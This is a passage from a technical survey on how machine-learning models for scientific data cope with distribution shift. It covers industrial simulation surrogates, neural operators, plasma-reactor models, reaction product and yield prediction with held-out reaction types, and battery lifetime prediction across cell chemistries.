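In a simulation, the solver applies the same equations to every set of inputs, so moving the inputs to a new range produces almost pure covariate shift. Running the solver on the new inputs also gives the correct outputs, apart from numerical error. When a surrogate fails this test, either it had too little data near the target or it extrapolated badly.

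### Four industrial simulations

The SIMSHIFT benchmark of Setinek and colleagues covers hot rolling, sheet metal forming, an electric motor and a heatsink. In the forming task, a punch bends a supported sheet, and the surrogate predicts the stresses and strains. In the motor task, the surrogate predicts the stress in a rotor at the speed where it would burst. In the heatsink task, it predicts the temperature, speed and pressure of air around cooling fins, using three-dimensional simulations that average 4.4 million points each. There are 4,000 simulations of forming and 3,195 of the motor, but only 512 of the heatsink.

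For each task, domain experts named the input with the most influence on the result. Setinek and colleagues then gave the source and the target non-overlapping ranges of that input, at three levels of difficulty, so the target lies outside the source's support. During training, the surrogates receive inputs and outputs from the source but only inputs from the target.

The study combined several kinds of surrogate with four adaptation methods, all versions of the feature alignment described in the previous section. The strength of the alignment penalty has to be chosen, and trying many strengths with four random starts each took 1,508 training runs. The table lists nRMSE at medium difficulty for the surrogate that did best on each target. GraphSAGE passes information between neighbouring points of the mesh, Transolver groups points by learned similarity, and PointNet gives each point a summary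 of the whole shape.

| Task | Surrogate | Source, unadapted | Source, adapted | Target, unadapted | Target, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.262 | 0.199 |
| Sheet forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.315 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

In hot rolling, the target error was about ten times the source error, and adaptation left that ratio almost unchanged. In forming and the motor task, the surrogates did about as well on the target as on the source with or without adaptation, so there was hardly any gap for adaptation to close. The heatsink surrogate also had a low ratio of target to source error, but only because its source error was high, probably because there were too few simulations.

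The improvement in hot rolling looks smaller in physical units than in nRMSE, which fell by 24% on the target. The adapted GraphSAGE model reduced the target's temperature error from 3.9 to 3.4 K (13%) and its error in one measure of stress from 15.7 to 13.6 megapascals (14%). The error in plastic strain, the most important field for later use, fell by only 3%. On the source, nRMSE fell by about a fifth although no single field's error changed by more than about 3%. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from how the average was calculated.

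Adaptation can also improve a surrogate's overall score while making it worse at predicting the quantity an engineer needs. In sheet forming, that quantity is the stress along a vertical line through the centre of the sheet. Adaptation lowered Transolver's overall target error from 0.072 to 0.055 but raised its relative error on this line from 0.032 to 0.132. The line error also rose for the other two surrogates, in one case from 0.175 to 0.705, so all three predicted this stress better without adaptation. Using target outcomes to choose the penalty did not prevent this, because the penalty was chosen to minimise the overall error.

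Setinek and colleagues checked the difficulty of their splits with the proxy A-distance, the classifier-based measure from the previous section. At medium difficulty it was 0.314 for the motor, 0.929 for forming, 1.765 for rolling and 1.767 for the heatsink, and the tasks with higher values had larger gaps between source and target error. However, they calculated it from the true output fields of both settings, so someone with a new recipe would have to run the target simulations that a surrogate is meant to avoid. The distance also predicted the size of the loss poorly, since rolling and the heatsink had almost the same value but very different ratios of target to source error.

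### Choosing a model without target outcomes

The user normally has to choose the strength of the penalty without target outcomes. Setinek and colleagues compared three rules for doing this. The simplest keeps the model with the lowest source error. Importance-weighted validation estimates the target error by reweighting source errors, and deep embedded validation is a variant of it. A fourth rule uses the target outcomes, so it gives the best result any rule could reach. The table lists the target nRMSE of GraphSAGE in hot rolling, where the unadapted model scored 0.262.

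| Adaptation method | Lowest source error | Importance-weighted validation | Deep embedded validation | Chosen with target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.197 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.304 | 0.224 | 1.189 | 0.209 |
| CMD | 1.031 | 0.294 | 1.934 | 0.209 |
| DANN | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.195 |

When target outcomes guide selection, all four adaptation methods beat the unadapted model, and their errors are within 0.014 of one another. Without target outcomes, only four of the twelve combinations of adaptation method and selection rule beat the unadapted model, and the worst has more than seven times its error. Setinek and colleagues conclude that selection arguably matters as much as the adaptation method, but for this surrogate and task it mattered far more.

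In theory, the two weighting rules cannot work here, because the ranges do not overlap, so the true weight of every source item is zero. They give an answer only because estimated weights are rarely exactly zero.

The adapted figure of 0.199 is also somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best pair of method and rule, which the study identified by target error. An engineer without target outcomes could not have known to prefer Deep CORAL to DANN.

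The choice of surrogate has the same problem. Before adaptation, GraphSAGE and Transolver had almost equal source errors in hot rolling, 0.025 and 0.027, but their target errors were 0.262 and 0.940. Transolver was the best surrogate for forming and the motor, so choosing a surrogate for rolling based on those tasks would have led to the wrong choice.

*Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) tests a lighter form of adaptation on the same benchmark. It suits a user who has a finished surrogate but not its training data. Before release, the developer stores eight source simulations whose features differ as much as possible, chosen by approximately maximising the determinant of ZᵀZ, where each row of Z contains the features of one simulation. When new inputs arrive, the method adjusts the part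 of the network that computes features until the means and variances of the features resemble those of the source. A penalty on errors for the eight stored simulations keeps the surrogate from losing what it learned, and importance-weighted validation sets the size of the adjustment.

Zimmel and colleagues report improvements of up to 7% outside the training distribution with negligible computation. A 7% reduction would lower the unadapted GraphSAGE error for hot rolling from 0.262 to 0.244, which is still about ten times the source error. The method assumes covariate shift and normally distributed features. These simulations are designed so that covariate shift holds, but a user would have to justify that assumption for measured data.

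### Neural operators across families of equations

SIMSHIFT's results depend heavily on which of its four tasks is considered. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) looked for patterns across five families of equations. The study compared three designs of neural operator, a network that maps an input field, such as the initial state of a fluid, to a solution field. The Fourier neural operator represents fields as sums of waves that span the whole domain, DeepONet processes the input field and the location of interest in separate networks, and the convolutional neural operator combines local patterns at several scales. Shikhman trained each design 50 times on each equation family, producing 750 models.

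Shikhman then tested each model outside its training range without adapting it. For each kind of change, Shikhman divided the model's worst error by its in-range error, so a ratio of 1 means the change did not increase the error.

| Equation | Change | Fourier | DeepONet | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (steady potentials) | Rougher coefficients | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Poisson | Different grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
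| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves) | Stronger nonlinearity | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | Lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes | Longer prediction | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Black–Scholes (option prices) | New type of payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.2 |

The Fourier operator had the lowest in-range error for all five equations, including the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which the table omits, but it lost the most accuracy in several tests. No design was the most robust in every test. The convolutional operator, for example, was the most robust on Poisson's equation and the least robust on new payoffs.

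These ratios favour models with high in-range error. A model that always predicts zero, for example, has a relative error of 100% in every setting and so gets a perfect ratio of 1. The convolutional operator's steady results on Poisson's equation are somewhat suspect for this reason, since it had the highest in-range error there. A factory should compare absolute errors in the target setting before choosing a design.

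Long predictions are difficult for a different reason. A model that predicts one time step ahead must use its own output as the next input, so its errors change the inputs it receives. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any difference between two inputs by at most L. Shikhman proves that the error after m steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹)

With ε = 1% and L = 0.8, the error limit never exceeds 5%. With L = 1.2, it is 26% after ten steps and 187% after twenty. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a long prediction will be accurate, even if the recipe does not change.

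### Flow at higher Reynolds numbers

The viscosity test in the table caused almost no loss, but another study of the same family of equations found a very large one. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (Shi, 2026) varied the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. A higher value gives the flow finer structure. Shi trained networks on 4,000 simulated flows at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at about 10,000 and 100,000. Each network took ten frames of a flow as input and predicted the next ten, one at a time. The table lists relative errors in per cent.

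| Method | Training range | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 1.11 | 46.68 | 63.08 |
| U-Net | 3.00 | 34.72 | 58.85 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | – | 61.08 | 64.93 |

The U-Net, a convolutional network with direct connections between its coarse and fine scales, had almost three times the Fourier operator's error in range but was clearly more accurate at 10,000. At 100,000 both did little better than assuming that the flow stands still. In one run, extending the U-Net's training from 10 to 50 passes through the data more than halved its in-range error, from 3.32% to 1.47%, but left its error at 10,000 unchanged at 33.86%.

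Even a method with no learned dynamics beat the Fourier operator at 10,000. It finds the stored source flow most similar to the current state and copies the frame that followed, with an error of 41.01%. A refined version compares compressed features of the flows and adds the change that followed the closest match, which reduced the error to 38.34%. When Shi let this version search with the true current state instead of its own last prediction, the error fell to 26.49%, so accumulated error accounts for about 12 percentage points. The stored flows still contained information useful in the new regime, but the method increasingly retrieved the wrong ones.

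The comparison between networks does not isolate the effect of design, because the U-Net has about 17 times as many parameters as the Fourier operator and the two had different training schedules. Changing only the batch size and regularisation lowered the U-Net's error from about 37% to 34%. Shi limits the conclusions to this one benchmark.

Shi's shift also combines covariate and conditional shift, because the same frames of a flow are followed by different ones in a less viscous fluid. All the training flows had the same viscosity, and the networks received the frames but not the viscosity. Shikhman's models received the viscosity as an input, which may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, although the sizes of the shifts and of the training sets also differed. This gives process engineers a reason to record such quantities and vary them in the training data, even when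 the equations are known.

### Plasma reactors and the electrode gap

The simulations closest to chip production model capacitively coupled plasmas, in which an alternating voltage between two electrodes ionises a gas. Etching tools use these plasmas to accelerate ions towards the wafer. *AI4Plasma II* (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varies the distance between the electrodes from 2 to 6 cm, along with the pressure, voltage and frequency. Moving an electrode changes the equipment rather than the recipe, and changes the shape of the region that the surrogate must describe.

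After training on 1,000 simulations, six surrogates had average errors of 0.85% to 1.64% over the whole plasma. In the thin layer next to the wafer, which matters most for etching, their errors in ion density ranged from 2.76% to 15.29%. All the test cases were within the training ranges, so the study shows that one surrogate can interpolate between gaps. It did not measure errors outside those ranges, such as at a gap of 8 cm.

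The accuracy required near the wafer also determines how many simulations a surrogate needs. The most data-efficient design, a version of the Fourier operator that first stretches every chamber onto a common shape, reached an overall error of 2% with 100 simulations but needed 1,000 to reach 5% near the wafer. Yang and colleagues reduced the 1,000 to 100 by giving more weight in training to places where the ion and electron densities differ, as they do near the electrodes. At 5.32 processor hours per simulation, this saved about 4,800 processor hours.

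In one experiment, they removed the gap from the inputs and retrained the surrogates. This resembles a factory pooling data from several machines without recording how they differ. The stretched Fourier operator's overall error rose from 0.90% to 7.31%, because stretching had erased the visible difference between chambers. The overall error of a network that predicts each point separately rose from 1.64% to 23.35%, and its error near the wafer reached 432%. The overall errors of the other four surrogates hardly changed, since they could infer the gap from the mesh or from the position of the walls. An unrecorded difference between machines can therefore greatly increase a model's error unless other inputs reveal it.

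A companion study with a fixed gap, *AI4Plasma I* (Zou, Liao and colleagues, 2026), measured how accuracy changes towards the edge of the training range. It varied voltage, pressure and frequency, and tested the surrogates on interior cases, at least 10% of the range away from every limit, and on the cases closest to a limit. After 800 two-dimensional training simulations, a U-Net had a median error of 0.126% in the interior and 0.701% near the edge. Transolver had a higher error in the interior, at 0.235%, but a lower one near the edge, at 0.550%. The Fourier operator needed 100 simulations to reach an error of 1% in the interior and 800 to reach it near the edge.

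Zou and colleagues make clear that this is not extrapolation, because even the edge cases lie inside the permitted ranges. But the difference between edge and interior cases matters more as recipes get longer. If settings are spread evenly over their ranges, 49% of three-setting recipes have at least one setting in the top or bottom 10% of its range, and 89% of ten-setting recipes do. A surrogate for a long recipe will therefore be used mostly near an edge, where an average over interior cases would overstate its accuracy.

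### What simulations leave out

Simulated chambers do not age as real ones do, through deposits and sensor drift. SIMSHIFT contains only steady-state problems, so it has no sequence of runs in which such a change could appear. Two simulated machines with the same inputs are also identical. The experiment with the hidden electrode gap comes closest to reproducing an unrecorded difference between machines, but the researchers knew what they had hidden and could restore it.

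A surrogate reproduces any errors in the simulation's equations. Its error against a real reactor can be as large as its error against the simulation plus the simulation's own error. Both plasma studies model pure argon, with the background gas fixed at 300 K, whereas an etching process uses reactive gases. Zou and colleagues include the electrons that ions knock out of the surfaces they hit, while Yang and colleagues set this emission to zero. At least one of these treatments must be inaccurate for any given reactor, but a surrogate could match either simulation to within 1%, so a close match would not show which treatment is inaccurate.

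## Chemical reaction data with whole reaction types held out

Records of real reactions avoid simulation errors because chemists measured the outcomes. Organic chemistry has millions of these records, sorted into named reaction types, so researchers can remove a whole type from the training data and test a model on it. They control the shift between training and test data less precisely than in a simulation, since a new reaction type usually also involves different molecules and conditions.

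### Predicting products and yields

In product prediction, a model predicts the main product of a reaction from the starting molecules. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test reactions for which the model's first answer exactly matches the recorded product. Top-5 accuracy counts a match among the first five answers. In yield prediction, the model takes the whole reaction as input and estimates how much product it gives, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

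SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO and acetic acid is CC(=O)O, and they react to form the ester ethyl acetate, CC(=O)OCC. A language model can treat the reaction as translation from one string to another. Other models receive a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, or a Morgan fingerprint, which counts the small groups of neighbouring atoms in a molecule and stores the counts in a list of fixed length. *Role-Aware Morgan Fingerprints for Reaction Yield Prediction* (Mirji, Madiyar and colleagues, 2026) combines the fingerprints of a reaction's ingredients and product with the differences between them, which show the groups that the reaction created or destroyed.

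### New patents, authors and years

In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict reaction products from SMILES strings. Their cleaned data contained 2.8 million reactions from over 200,000 US patent documents. The first experiment used a million of these for training and 100,000 for each of three tests.

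| What is new in the test | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reaction (random test) | 65% | 77% |
| The patent | 58% | 70% |
| The authors | 55% | 67% |

A patent often applies one reaction to many similar molecules, so a random train-test split leaves close relatives of most test reactions in the training data. The same happens with wafers from one furnace run. Accuracy depended even more on the dataset than on the type of split. The same kind of model reached 87.1% on an older patent benchmark, so accuracies are comparable only within one dataset.

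Bradshaw and colleagues ran a chronological test by training models on reactions up to various cutoff years between 1996 and 2020. Each model had just under 250,000 training reactions, so the later ones did not benefit from more data. Accuracy was lower on reactions from after a model's cutoff year and fell further as the gap grew. The 1996 model still correctly predicted some reactions from nearly 25 years later, probably because chemists continued to use many of the same reaction types.

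One reason for the decline is that chemists adopt new reactions. The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, first reported in 1994, uses palladium to attach nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The 1996 model was trained on one example of it and predicted 5% of about 16,000 test cases correctly. Later models trained on 26, 126, 520 and 1,684 examples reached 15%, 24%, 39% and 64% respectively. The extra examples may not explain all of this gain, because the later models were also trained on more recent reactions of other types. Some of their training examples could also have come from the same patents as the test cases, since this test set did not keep patents separate.

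### Whole reaction types removed

Bradshaw and colleagues then removed entire reaction types from the training data. For each type, they trained one model with no examples of it and another with 1,000, and tested both on further reactions of that type. The second model's results show how hard the type is to predict when examples are available.

| Type removed | Top-1, no examples | Top-1, 1,000 examples | Top-5, no examples | Top-5, 1,000 examples |
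|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triflate Suzuki | 83% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Chloro Suzuki | 74% | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| All Suzuki | 51% | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| Grignard with ester | 10% | 85% | 28% | 93% |
| Heck | 7% | 63% | 40% | 89% |

A Suzuki coupling joins a carbon fragment carrying boron to another carrying a group that leaves during the reaction, such as chlorine or triflate. When only the chlorine or triflate version was missing from training, the model lost little accuracy because the other Suzuki couplings remained. Removing all Suzuki couplings lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The model still predicted half the products correctly, perhaps because the data included the Kumada, Negishi and Stille couplings, which join carbon fragments in a similar way with other elements in place of boron.

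A Heck reaction attaches a carbon fragment to a carbon–carbon double bond. The model trained without Heck examples often joined the right fragments in the wrong place. Ignoring the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms raised its accuracy from 7% to 17%, and also accepting products with the fragment attached at the wrong position raised it to 42%. The model trained with 1,000 examples scored 63%, 85% and 89% by the same three standards. The right position depends on details such as the type of catalyst, and other reaction types contain little evidence about it.

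The Grignard failures had a different cause. A Grignard reagent is a compound of carbon and magnesium, and it usually adds to an ester twice because the first addition produces a molecule more reactive than the ester. Most other Grignard reactions in the data stop after one addition. The model without examples got 4.5% of the double additions right and the model with examples got 91.1%, while both got about 55% of the single additions right. When Bradshaw and colleagues fed the first model's product back in as a starting material, its accuracy on double additions rose to 49.7%. It could often predict each addition, but it had no examples showing that the recorded product comes after two. This fix depended on chemists already knowing which reactions continue, and a user with an unfamiliar reaction might not know this.

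### Heavy products and unfamiliar esters

Bradshaw and colleagues tested only one model design. Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues (2026) compared four, including their own, MAELLE, in *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*. For the tests of new chemistry, they trained on 304,228 patent reactions whose products averaged 312 grams per mole. One test set contained 38,909 reactions with heavier products, averaging 585 grams per mole. Another contained 1,779 reactions, nearly all of which form esters other than methyl esters. To reduce leakage, they dropped eight reaction classes that produce esters of ambiguous type.

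The table gives top-1 accuracy on the standard random test of the same patent collection, then the pattern of results on the two new test sets.

| Model | How it produces an answer | Standard test | Heavy products | Non-methyl esters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Transformer | Writes SMILES from SMILES | 88.6% | Falls rapidly with mass | Below MAELLE |
| Graph2SMILES | Writes SMILES from a graph | 90.3% | Falls less | Below MAELLE |
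| MEGAN | Edits atoms and bonds | 86.3% | Stable | Well below MAELLE |
| MAELLE | Moves pairs of electrons | 87.2% | Stable | Best |

The two models that write SMILES did best on the standard test but worst on heavy products. They have to reproduce the whole molecule, including the parts that do not react. If a model writes each symbol correctly with probability 0.998, it gets a 40-symbol product right 92% of the time and an 80-symbol product right 85% of the time. Accuracy on long strings can fall further than this, because they are rare in training and the error rate per symbol may rise.

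An editing model leaves the unreactive parts of a molecule unchanged. To make ethyl acetate, apart from moving hydrogen atoms, it only has to break one bond in the acid and form one to the ethanol. The same changes would form an ester in a molecule ten times as heavy, although the model would have more sites to choose from. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a simple reaction takes place on a large, complex ring. Both editing models predicted the product, while the other two models failed to reproduce the ring structure. Using edits as the output removed much of the need to extrapolate, as taking the logarithm did in the Arrhenius example.

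MAELLE also did much better than MEGAN on esters. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because its small electron moves pass through intermediate states similar to those in amide coupling, a related reaction in the training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the model without amide couplings, as Bradshaw and colleagues retrained theirs without the other Suzuki couplings. Methyl esters also remained in the training data, so the basic transformation was not entirely new.

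### Yields when every combination is on the plate

Yield models often learn from data collected on plates with many small wells, in which a robot tests every combination of a few ingredients. The standard Buchwald–Hartwig plates combine 15 aryl halides (rings that carry a halogen atom), 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and alter its behaviour), 3 bases and 23 additives. According to *Uncertainty-aware prediction of chemical reaction yields with graph neural networks*, 3,955 of these 4,140 combinations have reported yields. A similar Suzuki dataset has 5,760 combinations.

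In tests on randomly chosen reactions, the fingerprint model of Mirji and colleagues reached an R² of 0.969 on the Buchwald–Hartwig plates and 0.878 on the Suzuki plates. These scores are high partly because each test reaction has many close relatives. On a complete Buchwald–Hartwig grid, 41 other reactions (14 + 3 + 2 + 22) differ from a given test reaction in just one ingredient, and a random 70% training set would include about 29 of them. The test reactions are new combinations of molecules that already appear in the training set. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) treats high scores on such narrow data as limited evidence of broad generalisation.

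*Transfer learning for a foundational chemistry model* describes a stricter test on the same kind of plates, in which every reaction containing certain halides, ligands, bases or additives is left out of training. The training and test sets had markedly different yield distributions, and earlier modelling had found much higher error rates for unseen additives. Because there are only three bases, only three tests on a new base are possible, each using a model trained on the other two.

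Scores are also lower when the data contain more kinds of molecule, even in random tests. *RxnCLF* (Zheng, Donofrio and colleagues, 2026) compared four models at the drug company Merck. The table lists their average R² on two public datasets and two of Merck's own.

| Dataset | RxnCLF | YieldBERT | GIN | Chemprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Buchwald–Hartwig plates | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.617 |
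| Couplings of 342 halides and 348 amines | 0.769 | 0.659 | 0.597 | 0.726 |
| About 29,000 Merck carbon–nitrogen couplings | 0.484 | 0.397 | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| About 26,000 Merck amide formations | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.358 | 0.395 |

The second dataset covers only 4,088 of its 119,016 possible pairs, so the training set contains far fewer reactions similar to each test reaction. Chemprop was the worst model on the standard plates but the second best on this dataset, so scores on narrow plates are a poor basis for choosing a model for varied chemistry.

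*The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* used the standard plates as a control after many models had done badly on a varied set of amide couplings. The models' R² values on the plates ranged from 0.474 to 0.934, and even the lowest was above the best result on the amide couplings. Weak models therefore don't explain the lower scores. Because the test reactions were chosen at random, those scores reflect sparse and noisy data, and scores on withheld chemistry could be lower still.

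*RxnPFN* (2026) introduces a model and tests it on data split by reaction pair, so no pair appears in both the training and test sets. The test withholds particular pairs, not a whole reaction type. For Heck yields, the mean absolute error was 10.9 percentage points, and 56% of predictions were within 10 points of the measured value. For yields of an asymmetric oxidation, the error was 10.4 points, and 64% of predictions were within 10 points. This accuracy may be enough to rule out very poor conditions, but it often won't distinguish a yield of 75% from one of 85%.

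More varied training data can improve transfer. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* attributes poor results on unseen molecules and conditions to noisy notebook data and to plate data that are narrow and scattered. The study combined published plate data with new experiments and used the model to help choose further reactions to run. The model predicted outcomes for new molecules and conditions better than earlier methods did, and laboratory experiments confirmed its reagent recommendations.

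### What laboratory records omit

Electronic laboratory notebooks contain the reactions that a company's chemists chose to run, so they are closer to real use than plate data. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a study by Wiest, Chawla and colleagues in which a deep learning model did well on plate data but surprisingly poorly on a drug company's historical records. This is partly because the records are more varied and partly because the people who wrote them left out information that affects the yield.

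Failed reactions are the best-known omission, and they are scarcest in published data because chemists seldom publish them. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* describes an unsuccessful attempt to predict Buchwald–Hartwig yields from a mixture of papers, patents, notebooks and plates. The academic and patent data had higher yields than the rest. Suppose a catalyst gives a 70% yield in three attempts out of ten and nothing in the other seven. Its average yield is 21%, but a model trained only on the successes will predict 70%. Reweighting the data cannot correct this, because the data contain no failed attempts to weight more heavily.

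Plates have the opposite bias. Mirji and colleagues regard the many yields near zero as real but overrepresented failures, because a robot tests every combination, including ones a chemist would reject. A model can then get a good overall score by predicting the failures well, even if it is inaccurate for the high yields chemists want. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* argues that failures are especially valuable where successful reactions are sparse and a model has to extrapolate. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends collecting failures through electronic notebooks and deliberate plate experiments.

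Missing procedural details create conditional shift. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* lists reagent purification, mixing and temperature changes among the details that reaction datasets omit. So many entries in Merck's carbon–nitrogen data did not list reagents that Zheng and colleagues left reagents out of the model's inputs. Two reactions with the same starting materials and product but different catalysts therefore give the model the same input, although one may work and the other fail.

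Scale can have the same effect. The Suzuki plates used nanomoles of material, and 100 nanomoles of a product with a molar mass of 400 grams per mole weighs 0.04 milligrams. A production batch may weigh kilograms. Large vessels lose heat more slowly for their volume and are harder to mix evenly, so the same listed recipe can give a different yield. A model trained only on plate data could not learn this effect, even if the scale were recorded.

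### How new a held-out chemistry is

In all such tests, a chemistry with a new name may still be close to the training data, as the success with chloro Suzuki couplings suggests. A benchmark on solid materials shows how much the choice of group matters. In *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. Their dataset contained measured band gaps for 1,705 materials. They trained five neural networks on computed band gaps, then fitted them to the measurements.

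The networks' average error was 27% of the measured gap in a random test and 29% when the test held out whole chemical systems, which are particular sets of elements such as zinc and sulphur. With that system held out, the training data can still contain zinc selenide and cadmium sulphide, so the networks can still train on both elements. The error rose to 33% when the test held out groups of the periodic table, and averaged 48% when it held out whole material families, such as oxides or silicides. That average weights each family equally, though the silicides, with an error of 111%, had only eight compounds. Weighting the families by their number of compounds lowers it to 36%, still the highest of the four.

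A test's distance from the training data is one measure of how new it is. Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the average distance from each test reaction to its five nearest training reactions, using fingerprints of the starting molecules and, separately, of the difference between product and starting molecules. New patents and authors differed from the training data mainly in their starting molecules, new reaction types mainly in their transformations, and later years in both. Large distances were more common for the Heck, Grignard and all-Suzuki tests than for the two easier Suzuki tests, so distance gave some indication of difficulty. However, the fingerprints excluded reagents, so the distances did not account for new catalysts or solvents.

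Distances within a model's own learned features need more caution. Zheng and colleagues found that reactions from outside their pretraining data fell among familiar reactions of the same class, and took this as a sign of generalisation. It could also mean that the new reactions were similar to the old ones, and 3 of the 15 starting molecules in the standard plates did occur in the pretraining data. A model may also place two reactions close together because its features omit whatever makes their outcomes differ.

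A more direct check is to retrain the model without the suspected relatives, as in the Suzuki experiment. Another is to compare the model with a simple rule that copies the outcome of the nearest training reaction. If the rule does as well, the test provides little evidence that the model can extrapolate. A model tested on a withheld reaction type may also have learned from later reactions that chemists developed from it, so Bradshaw and colleagues recommend testing by date and by reaction type together. Training only on data from before the reaction's discovery would remove those later reactions.

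## Battery ageing across cell chemistries

Finding out how long a battery cell lasts can take months or years. Engineers charge and discharge it repeatedly until its capacity, the amount of charge it delivers in each cycle, falls to a threshold, usually 80% of its nominal value. The number of cycles this takes is called the cycle life. Learned models predict cycle life from the voltage and current in the first cycles, often the first 100. Battery makers most want these predictions for cells with new materials, for which hardly any complete tests exist.

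### Why an early signal depends on the chemistry

Lithium-ion cells differ mainly in the cathode (the positive electrode), which is commonly made of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) or oxides of nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC). Cells also lose capacity in different ways. Fast charging can deposit metallic lithium on the negative electrode, while a film that grows on the same electrode uses up lithium even when charging is slow. The mix of mechanisms depends on the cell's materials and use, so an early sign of one mechanism may be useless for a cell that ages by another.

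Even the early trend in capacity can mislead. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public data on small cylindrical cells with tests of large pouch cells, which have a flexible casing. Over the first 50 cycles, the small cells lost capacity or stayed level, but some of the pouch cells gained capacity, possibly because their electrodes swelled inside a rigid fixture and made better contact. Most of the pouch cells later lost capacity at an increasing rate, whereas most of the small cells lost it at a steady or slowing rate.

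Chemistries also differ in how flat their voltage curves are, and whether flatness helps a model depends on the feature it uses. An LFP cell stays at nearly the same voltage for most of its discharge, while the voltage of an NMC cell falls steadily. Suppose the voltage falls by 50 millivolts over the middle 60% of the discharge in an LFP cell and by 600 millivolts in an NMC cell. If ageing lowers both curves by 10 millivolts, the charge delivered by the time the cell reaches a given voltage drops by 12 percentage points in the LFP cell and by 1 point in the NMC cell. A feature based on capacity at fixed voltages is therefore much more sensitive to ageing in LFP than in NMC. However, the flat curve magnifies a 10-millivolt sensor error just as much, and *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (Lim and See, 2026) suggests that flatness may make the shape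 of the curve less informative than in other chemistries.

A much-cited linear model from 2019 uses a feature of this kind. It subtracts the curve of capacity against voltage in an early cycle from the curve in cycle 100 and takes the variance of the difference. *FlowBatt* (Eivazi, Sharaawy and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on two benchmarks for this model, an extended version with more features from the discharge curve, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the paper's own network, also called FlowBatt. The table gives root mean squared errors in cycles.

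| Model | LFP cells of one type | Mixed chemistries |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of the training cells | 399 | 573 |
| Variance feature | 138 | 521 |
| Several discharge features | 86 | 1,743 |
| Random forest | 140 | 211 |
| FlowBatt | 67 | 179 |

The variance feature removed about two thirds of the error on LFP cells but less than a tenth on the mixed set. The extended version was much better on LFP cells, but on the mixed set its error was three times that of a constant prediction. Its average percentage error there was still lower than the constant's (47% against 59%), so a few extreme predictions probably caused most of the squared error. A random forest cannot make such predictions because it averages lifetimes from the training data. *An open access tool for exploring machine learning model choice* reports that a much-cited linear model similarly failed on other datasets, giving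 physically impossible lifetimes for many cells. The linear model's features were probably specific to the way LFP cells age under fast charging.

### Mixed-chemistry and unseen-chemistry tests

A mixed-chemistry test covers several chemistries that all occur in the training data, while an unseen-chemistry test covers one that does not. Papers describe success on either as generalisation across chemistries, but a model can pass a mixed-chemistry test by identifying the type of cell and predicting its average life, just as a wafer model can score well by identifying the run. If half the cells have a chemistry that lasts 400 cycles on average and half have one that lasts 1,200, with a standard deviation of 100 cycles within each, this method alone gives an R² of 0.94. It can't be used for an unseen chemistry, because the training data contain no cells from which to learn that chemistry's average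 life.

In an early study of several chemistries, *Feature Engineering for Machine Learning Enabled Early Prediction of Battery Lifetime* (2022), Paulson, Kubal and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory calculated 396 features from the voltage and current of 300 pouch cells with six cathode chemistries. On a mixed-chemistry test, the mean absolute error in predicted lifetime was 78 cycles with data from the first 100 cycles and 103 cycles with data from the first cycle alone. A cell has hardly aged after one cycle, so much of this accuracy probably came from initial differences between types of cell.

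Paulson and colleagues also withheld whole cathodes from training and concluded that models could predict lifetimes for unseen cathodes. The error of 78 cycles comes from a different test. But four of the six cathodes were NMC in different proportions, so withholding one of them left three close relatives in the training data, much as chloro Suzuki couplings had relatives among the other Suzuki couplings.

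Rahmanian and colleagues introduced ARCANA in 2024. It is a recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. ARCANA handled several chemistries and cycling protocols, but a new chemistry required fine-tuning, or further training on cells of that type. FlowBatt's average error was 11% on the mixed benchmark, where the chemistries were also present in training. Eivazi and colleagues state that their tests do not establish generalisation to unseen chemistries or protocols, and they recommend holding out entire chemistries from training.

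### BatteryLife

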